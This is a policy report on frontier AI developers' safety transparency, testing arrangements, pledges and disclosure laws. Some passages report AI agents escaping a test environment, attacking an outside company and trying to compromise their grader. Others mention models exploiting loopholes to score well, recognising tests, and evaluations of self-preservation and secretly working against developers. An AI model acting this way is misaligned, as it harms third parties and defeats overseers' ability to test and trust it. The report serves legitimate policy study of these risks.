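The two highest grades went to public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic is one, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can choose most of its board. OpenAI is another, and a non-profit foundation controls it. That control may mean less than it appears to, because nine of the foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company.

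| Developer | Structure | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety grade, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Private public benefit corporation | 46 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Private public benefit corporation under a non-profit | 35 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company whose founders hold most of the votes | 41 | C |
| Meta | Listed, founder-controlled | 31 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Listed | Not scored | D- |
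| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed company | 26 | D- |
| xAI | Founder-controlled | 14 | F |
| DeepSeek | Private, under the hedge fund High-Flyer | 32 | F |
| Mistral | Private | 18 | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. In October 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* described OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as private, though xAI has close links to SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies.

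If legal structure made no difference, the two public benefit corporations would still take the top two of nine places about once in 36 times. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the same calculation applies to anything that only Anthropic and OpenAI have in common. Both are based in San Francisco, both began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe, and neither had another large business to rely on. Nine companies are too few to tell whether legal structure or one of these other traits matters.

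A comparison of listed and private companies is just as unreliable. In the 2025 transparency index, the five listed companies averaged 46 and the other eight averaged 37. The listed companies scored higher only because of one outlier, IBM, without which they would average 34. There is no clear pattern among founder-controlled companies either, as Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

Changes within one company are more informative, because much else about the company stays the same. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout the three years in which its transparency score went from 54 to 60 and then to 31. In 2026 Meta published a detailed safety report for Muse Spark, and its grade rose from a D to a D+. His control stayed constant, so it can't explain these changes. The panel noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a leadership reshuffle. The people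 who run an AI division may therefore matter more than the company's owners, although one company is weak evidence for that too.

OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of whether ownership affects a developer's grade, because its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The institute still gave OpenAI a C+ in the winter 2025 edition, then a C in summer 2026. The lower grade is almost no evidence about the effect of the new structure, because a non-profit controlled OpenAI both before and after the change, and the institute added two indicators and a new panel member between those editions.

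### Late and missing reports

Several developers released important models in 2025 before they published the accompanying system card, or never published one:

| Model | Released in 2025 | System card or similar report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April | Short model card, no technical report |
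| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August |

The companies' reasons mostly concerned which releases need a report. Google told the news site TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But within days Google had opened the model to free users of its chatbot. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card. The company had first offered deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and published the card when it extended access. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish the results at the time.

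Competition may have contributed to the delays. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep ahead of rivals. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. A company that times a release to match a rival's may well have the model ready before it has finished the report.

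However, competition does not explain which companies published late. Anthropic faced the same rivals but published a long system card on the day it released Claude 4 in May 2025. Developers can evidently publish on time if they make it a condition of release. Competition probably tempts companies to publish late, but whether they do depends on their own rules.

There is also little sign that customers punished the companies that published late, which they would have to do for unravelling to occur. Safety researchers at rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic did publicly criticise xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report. xAI published one about a month later, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

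California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with new frontier models, so the 2025 releases, which came before this requirement, are better evidence of what companies publish voluntarily.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers have also said they may weaken their safeguards if competitors do not match them. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it might follow its own safety framework only if others in the industry adopted similar measures. Two months later OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to check first that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

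Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, though a footnote allowed some relaxation if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection. Its February 2026 policy dropped the commitment to pause on its own. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on how far ahead of its competitors it is. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone.

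This argument treats safeguards as strategic complements, meaning that one company's safeguards are worth more when its rivals have them too. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that could help a criminal write malicious software. If only one company blocks such requests, the criminal uses the other model, and the first company has paid for a safeguard that prevents little harm. If both block them, the criminal can't use either model for this. The argument is weaker if the models differ in ability, because the criminal would then have to settle for a worse one, or if one company's restraint would persuade others to follow.

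The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unconvinced. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute warned of a race to the bottom in which each company points to another's lower standards. If every company may relax its standards when one does, the least careful company could in effect set the standard for all of them. Anthropic also worries about the least careful company, but expects it to win if the others stop, while the institute expects the others to lower their standards if they continue.

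None of these clauses gives a company a good reason to withhold its evaluations. The safeguard in the example loses most of its value when the other company has none, but readers learn just as much about a model from a published evaluation when rivals publish nothing. A promise to pause could discourage honest reporting. A company that would lose $500 million by delaying a model that crosses a danger threshold has a strong reason to test less thoroughly or read an unclear result generously. Without the promise, it loses less by reporting the danger. Anthropic's 2026 policy weakened the company's promise to act, but also committed it to publish regular risk reports and provided for outside reviews of them.

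Rivals can also match each other's stronger commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company would do the same, according to International Business Times. That promise doesn't by itself require either company to let the public see what the evaluators find.

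### Do customers and staff reward safety reporting?

Companies that sell to other businesses have a commercial reason to report on safety, because a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were much more open:

| Main customers | Companies | Average score | Average risk indicators met, out of 5 |
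| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses | 4 | 68 | 3.0 |
| Both | 7 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Consumers | 2 | 22.5 | 0.5 |

IBM advertises its models as trustworthy enough for business use, and its score supports that claim. But the high average for business suppliers comes from three of the four, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Amazon scored 39, lower than Anthropic and Google. All four suppliers wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. One of the companies that declined to take part said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. It may have preferred to answer customers' questions privately. Large buyers of AI chips can also get information without its being published, by testing the chips themselves.

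Buyers who run a model on their own computers may have the greatest need for published results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, who says such a buyer wants to know that the model is reasonably safe by default. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on 17 tests. Its results show why buyers might not want to rely on the tests a developer chooses to publish, since the choice of model and test can greatly change how safe the developer looks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted hidden malicious instructions better than any other model. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes to get a good score in 62.8 per cent of the scenarios that tested for this, while OpenAI's best model did so in 0.8 per cent.

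Kolter also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives him an interest in how OpenAI's models compare. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

The evidence that safety reporting attracts staff is weaker. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped, but the company was also growing quickly and had fewer employees for OpenAI to recruit. Even if safety does attract researchers, published evaluations may not be the reason, because the field is small enough that many applicants can ask a friend inside the company how seriously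 it takes its tests.

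## What has brought AI developers into shared safety tests?

Governments and public pressure have drawn the leading AI developers into several joint arrangements since 2023, but most of these are not shared benchmarks. In some, officials test the models and the public learns little about the results. In others, companies describe their safety practices without running a common test. Only two of the main arrangements have put rival models through the same tests and published the results by name, and one of those was a one-off exercise between two companies.

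### Two rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic looked for signs that a model flattered users, tried to preserve itself or helped people do harm, and tested whether it could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether Anthropic's Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, and whether users could get around their safeguards through prompting.

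The companies published their results on the same day in August. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude handled conflicting instructions well and recognised the limits of its knowledge, but was weaker at resisting attempts to get round its safeguards.

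Anthropic's tests let readers compare its models with OpenAI's under the same conditions. But a company has probably trained its own models to avoid the faults it tests for, which would bias the comparison in its favour. Anthropic's favourable finding about OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini went against its own interest, so it is more convincing than a finding that Claude had done better.

No law required OpenAI and Anthropic to take part in the exercise. OpenAI (2025) said it supported accountable and transparent evaluation, and Anthropic wanted to help the field of testing mature. The exercise also exposed them to little risk. Both had released newer models before the results came out, so each could say it had already made improvements. Since both published, neither had to show its faults alone, and each company's willingness to be examined probably depended on the other's.

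### Government tests

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a US government centre test their models, according to MeriTalk. The centre is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then, the two older agreements had been renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

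The centre tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that officials can see what the models can do, not just what they refuse to do. Some testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

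In June the White House was publicly pressing Meta to join the US government's AI model tests, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* overlooked Meta when it concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part.

Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both governments as voluntary, and Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft also signed an agreement with the British institute. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said rigorous testing was essential to building trust in AI and helped the company stay ahead of risks such as criminal misuse.

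These developers submit to a test without publishing the result. Similarly, almost every American heart-surgery programme joined the heart-surgery registry, but many kept their ratings private. Testing helps a developer learn about its model's weaknesses before criminals do. The developer may also get help from officials that it can't easily buy, because some of what they know about weapons is secret.

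The public has seen less of these tests over time. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint findings on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that by November 2026 the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press investigation, adds that the White House had asked officials at the centre, by then renamed again, to report to it informally. A developer that wants its good results confirmed publicly can no longer count on this centre to do so.

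The White House invited AI companies to review a new framework for testing AI models at the start of August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised this voluntary framework but not released it.

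### A benchmark with public grades

AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, is the closest thing in AI safety to the shared benchmarks that health plans have. MLCommons, the consortium that also runs the MLPerf speed tests, gives each model about 12,000 prompts that developers haven't seen. The prompts cover 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and weapons. Other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the rules.

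The grade depends on how often a model breaks the rules compared with a reference based on smaller, freely available models. Suppose the reference gives unacceptable answers to 2 per cent of the prompts:

| Grade | Unacceptable answers |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | Above 6% |

The first results covered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others. Two Claude models were rated "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model were rated "good", and no model was rated "excellent".

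MLCommons ran these tests itself, so a grade is not evidence that the developer chose to publish it. The benchmark is also narrower than the government tests because it measures only how a chatbot answers harmful requests. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make them if someone gets past its safeguards.

### Promises and questionnaires

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would each publish a safety framework explaining how they would identify and manage severe risks. The commitments let each company choose its own tests and danger thresholds, so the published policies are hard to compare.

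Since February 2025, AI developers have been able to answer a questionnaire under the Hiroshima Process, which was begun by the G7 group of rich democracies. It covers seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Because every developer gets the same questions, readers can more easily compare what companies say they do, though they can't compare how the companies' models perform.

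Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must write a report on each of their riskiest models, including how they intend the model to behave. These reports go mainly to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

The Future of Life Institute recorded which of nine developers had joined these three arrangements by 3 June 2026. The table adds the US testing agreements that NIST has announced:

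| Developer | US testing agreement | Hiroshima answers | Seoul commitments | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Yes | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Yes | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | Yes | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| xAI | 2026 | No | Signed, framework published | Safety and security chapter only |
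| Meta | Not by June 2026 | No | Signed, framework published | Declined |
| Mistral | Not listed | No | Signed, no framework | Signed |
| Z.ai | Not listed | No | Signed, no framework | No public stance |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not listed | No | Not signed | No public stance |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | No | Not signed | No public stance |

All six developers based in G7 countries signed in Seoul, but only three answered the Hiroshima questionnaire. Signing required only a promise, which Mistral and Z.ai had still not kept 16 months after the deadline. The questionnaire requires detailed answers that anyone can read and compare with a rival's. The work involved may have deterred a small company like Mistral, but Meta has plenty of staff and wrote a detailed safety report on its model in 2026. The prospect of direct comparison may have deterred Meta more than the work did.

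The three companies that joined everything also have the institute's three highest grades, partly because taking part counts towards them.

### How well companies kept an earlier promise

We learn little from a company signing a commitment unless someone checks what it did afterwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed 16 companies against eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. The companies had promised, for example, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect the files that contain a trained model, and to report publicly on capabilities and risks.

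The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. For instance, to earn a point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and have documents showing that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions and settled the rest by discussing them with their colleagues.

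The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest with 13. Companies that signed early did much better, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry safety body:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
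| Other companies | 10 | 40.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. Later signatories had two fewer months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months, so that difference probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

The table's two comparisons are nearly the same, because the July 2023 group consists of the forum's six members and one other company, Inflection. Inflection scored only 36.7 per cent, about as low as the weakest of the September signatories, so early signing did not go with a high score for the one company in the group outside the forum. Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024, but without it early signing cannot be separated from forum membership.

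Some of the gap may also arise because the promises suited companies that build large models. The September group included Nvidia, Palantir and Scale AI, whose main business lay elsewhere. A company with no advanced model of its own has little reason to describe how it protects one. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the promise to protect such models. The study gives the average score as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure can be right, because with 11 zeros and a highest score of 66.7 per cent, the average could not exceed 20.8 per cent.

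Other scores are too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they made no models that produced either.

All 16 companies published their models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing private information with the government, because they had signed the 2024 testing agreements. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a zero may mean that a company acted but did not disclose it. The study also cannot show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before 2023 and a company like OpenAI might have done much of this anyway.

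### The pledges of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. That September, both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions (NPR, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

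Each company can choose its evaluator and negotiate the terms, so two audits may not test the same things. Making them much more comparable would be hard at present. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test setting. If researchers can't yet agree on a reliable test of whether a model would deceive its developer, a common score for deception could mislead readers more than two separate reports would.

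### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic has come closest to keeping its pledge. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR decides what to publish about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers that something was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

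Readers of METR's report will therefore know when something has been withheld, and will have an outsider's opinion of the reason. In the 1990s, people comparing health plans that hadn't published results often didn't know that anything had been withheld.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* had reported in October that the first embedded evaluator would be the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to the embedding of firms that have other significant business with the lab. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei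 modelli Claude* says that evaluators must be independent, for example by not owning shares in the company or taking its money. Accenture does not seem to meet that requirement.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, but on narrower terms. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets them out:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
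| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

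Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it looks bad. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, they can talk only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for much less than Altman had promised.

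Staff may also be reluctant to talk to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said, either publicly or to CNBC for *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

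METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its reports on them won't be comparable in the way two HEDIS scores are. It can look into incidents and general practices at Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. If METR reported more problems at Anthropic, the most likely explanation might be that it had examined more there.

Google had already tried a different approach in a pilot described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, tested a Google model without letting Google see the test prompts. Secret prompts prevent a developer from training its model to pass, and would suit a test that several companies take. No evaluator with employee-level access seems to have started work at Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia by early December, though the accord didn't require that access.

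### Where the law requires reporting

Some of what developers once volunteered is now compulsory:

| Place | Starting date | Main duties of the largest developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | August 2025 | Test their riskiest models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities |
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a summary of the risk assessment with each new frontier model |
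| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state |
| Illinois | January 2028 | Pay for independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries |

The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026. The Illinois audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

None of these laws specifies a test that every developer must run. EU law calls for standardised methods, but the Future of Life Institute expects the relevant standards in August 2027 at the earliest. Until then, developers can comply with all of these laws using tests they choose themselves. The laws therefore do more to get developers to publish something than to make the results comparable.

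### Volunteering or preparing for a law?

Companies have legal duties whether or not they sign the EU code, so those that sign are not really volunteering. Following the code is one way to show that they are meeting those duties. Meta declined to sign but still has to meet them.

Mistral's choices suggest that the law made a difference. The company, which is French and sells to European customers, signed the EU code but hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul or answered the Hiroshima questionnaire, neither of which had legal force. Meta published its framework but refused to sign the code. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but Meta's refusal shows that linking a code to the law doesn't guarantee that companies will sign it.

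Legislation may have partly shaped even the Seoul frameworks. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Companies can therefore come to use frameworks they first wrote to keep a promise as part of their legal compliance.

The US testing agreements are harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in the same week that California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, which the governor later vetoed. The three agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the Trump administration might require testing before release. But such agreements take time to negotiate, so the timing is only weak evidence that the prospect of regulation persuaded the companies.

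The government could also apply pressure in other ways. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, ordered Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. Developers may reasonably want good relations with a department that can do that, even if no law requires them to submit their models. But Anthropic had already been cooperating with the centre for nearly two years, so taking part did not protect it from the order.

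AI developers more likely agreed to embedded evaluators because of the summer's incidents and a wish to avoid federal regulation than to comply early with a law. NPR took the White House accord as a sign that no federal regulation was coming for now. The Illinois governor signed the audit requirement in July, two months before the pledges, but it doesn't take effect until 2028. It also concerns whether a company complies with its obligations, which OpenAI's four evaluators won't examine.

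If the companies signed the accord to keep regulators away, they resemble the firms in Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, which disclose more for that reason. Six companies signed on the same day, so none had to volunteer alone. But the accord let each company decide how much an evaluator could see, and a company that gives little access can still benefit if its rivals' openness persuades the government not to regulate.

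## Would arrangements that worked in healthcare and computing work for AI safety tests?

Some might work, but those that rely on customers' choices would probably help least. Unlike a patient who suffers for choosing a bad hospital, the buyer of an unsafe AI model might escape much of the harm, which could fall on people who never bought it. Other obstacles are that few companies could take part in a shared test, some results are risky to publish, and the tests go out of date quickly.

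### Harm to people who aren't customers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped from their closed test environment, and roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model. Customers couldn't have punished OpenAI for withholding that model's safety results, because they couldn't buy the model.

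The earlier example, in which publishing costs $10 per customer and buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect, shows how much this matters. Suppose the score now measures a model's safety, and buyers pay only 20 cents a point because most of the harm would fall on others. The threshold for publishing is:

0.2t − 10 = 0.2 × t/2, so t = 100

Nobody gains by publishing, even though buyers interpret silence correctly. When they paid $1 a point, every organisation that scored above 20 published.

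Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believes developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That is plausible for a model that deletes its owner's files, but much less so for one that helps a stranger make a weapon, since the same model could serve every other customer very well.

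### About ten developers

More than 2,400 hospitals took part in the American stroke registry, but only about ten companies develop AI at or near the frontier. With so few companies, it should be easier to notice when one doesn't publish its results, as it probably was among the 15 Dutch heart-surgery centres. But it is also harder to keep each member's results anonymous in a small group. If six developers share their scores privately and publish only the average, each can subtract its own score and learn the average of the other five. In a registry of a thousand hospitals, that calculation would reveal almost nothing about a particular rival.

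An average of ten developers' results is also an unstable standard. The surgeons' registry rated each centre against a national benchmark, but with so few developers, one new AI model could noticeably change the benchmark for everyone else.

### Results that are risky to publish

A chip maker can advertise a fast MLPerf time, but a developer that reports its model could help make a biological weapon may attract regulators and lawsuits, and show criminals which model to try. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The forum represents the companies that would face these consequences, but the fear is reasonable.

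Unlike health plans, AI developers also have an incentive not to test carefully. A health plan that searched its patients' charts for missing mammograms usually got a higher HEDIS score, but a developer that works hard to find out what its model can do gets a more alarming result. If a model succeeds at a hacking task on 10 per cent of attempts, a developer that tries once will probably record a failure, while one that tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

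Developers can reduce the danger of misuse without withholding the whole result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. This doesn't remove the legal risk of admitting that a model is dangerous.

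### Tests that wear out

Health plans have reported mammography rates since the 1990s, but an AI test can stop being useful much sooner. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's principles describe two reasons (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *What information should AI evaluators share?*). A test can't distinguish between models once they all score very highly, and if its questions become public, later models may learn the answers in training.

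Scores on one virology test, for example, had stopped rising. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that OpenAI's report gave its o1 and o3 models the same score, 59 per cent, on a version with one correct answer per question. The test's designers later used a harder version, in which a model had to pick every correct answer, and o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44. The scores in OpenAI's report therefore did not show that a dangerous skill had improved.

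Models may also recognise a test. Holland & Knight report that the agents in the July incident tried to compromise the system grading them, which suggests they had noticed it. A model that recognises a safety test could behave well only during the test. Intel's compiler also relied on prior knowledge of a speed test, but a model might do something similar without any engineer intending it.

The Canadian institute suggests that impartial outsiders keep a large share of the questions secret, but a model might still recognise a secret question as a test. Replacing tests that have stopped being useful is normal in computing, where SPEC dropped a program that compilers had been tuned to speed up. But frequent replacement makes it harder to see whether models are becoming safer, because scores from different years come from different tests.

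### What a comparable report would contain

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for what developers should report when they test an AI model's chemical or biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover the threat the test concerns, how the developer built and graded the test, how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and the conclusions. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum.

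For instance, a developer should say which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before running the test. In the standard's example, science graduates without specialist training score 60 per cent on a laboratory test. A model that scores below 60 per cent probably lacks expert skill, while one that scores higher needs more testing. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer could see a score of 65 and then decide that only 70 was worrying.

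Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23, but each report generally met far fewer on any one test:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
| --- | --- |
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
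| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

None gave an example question, full details of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, or concrete results that would have changed its conclusions. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts took the harder version of the test.

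The three researchers also helped write STREAM, so they were grading reports against their own standard. However, they let the companies challenge the grades, and they chose unusually detailed reports, so most others would probably have done worse. The reports came out before STREAM did.

STREAM makes descriptions of tests comparable, but not necessarily the results. HEDIS specifies how every plan should calculate the same number, whereas two developers could meet all of STREAM's criteria with different tests. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded one system card that reported on 23 private hacking challenges, which a rival could not easily have repeated. A report can also satisfy STREAM while describing a poor test or a dangerous model, because the standard covers only the reporting.

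The Canadian principles apply to tests of any risk and to outside evaluators as well as developers. Evaluators should state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, any conflict of interest and the uncertainty in the results. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent on similar questions, so a rival's score of 87 doesn't prove it is better. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a weapons test with only 33 questions. A model that answered 20 of those correctly could plausibly score anywhere from about 44 to 75 per cent on similar questions.

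The institute treats openness as the default but separates three audiences. Developers may need to know exactly how an evaluator got past their safeguards, and trusted bodies such as governments can receive some of these details under controls. The public should get enough detail to judge the result but not to repeat the attack. This system depends on a trusted body to check what the public can't see, and the US government's testing centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

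### Five ways to change a developer's decision

In a confidential pool, developers can learn from one another before the public sees anything. The Frontier Model Forum already runs one for Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies share information about model weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use it only for safety and security. The forum says this has led to concrete improvements, though outsiders have little way to check.

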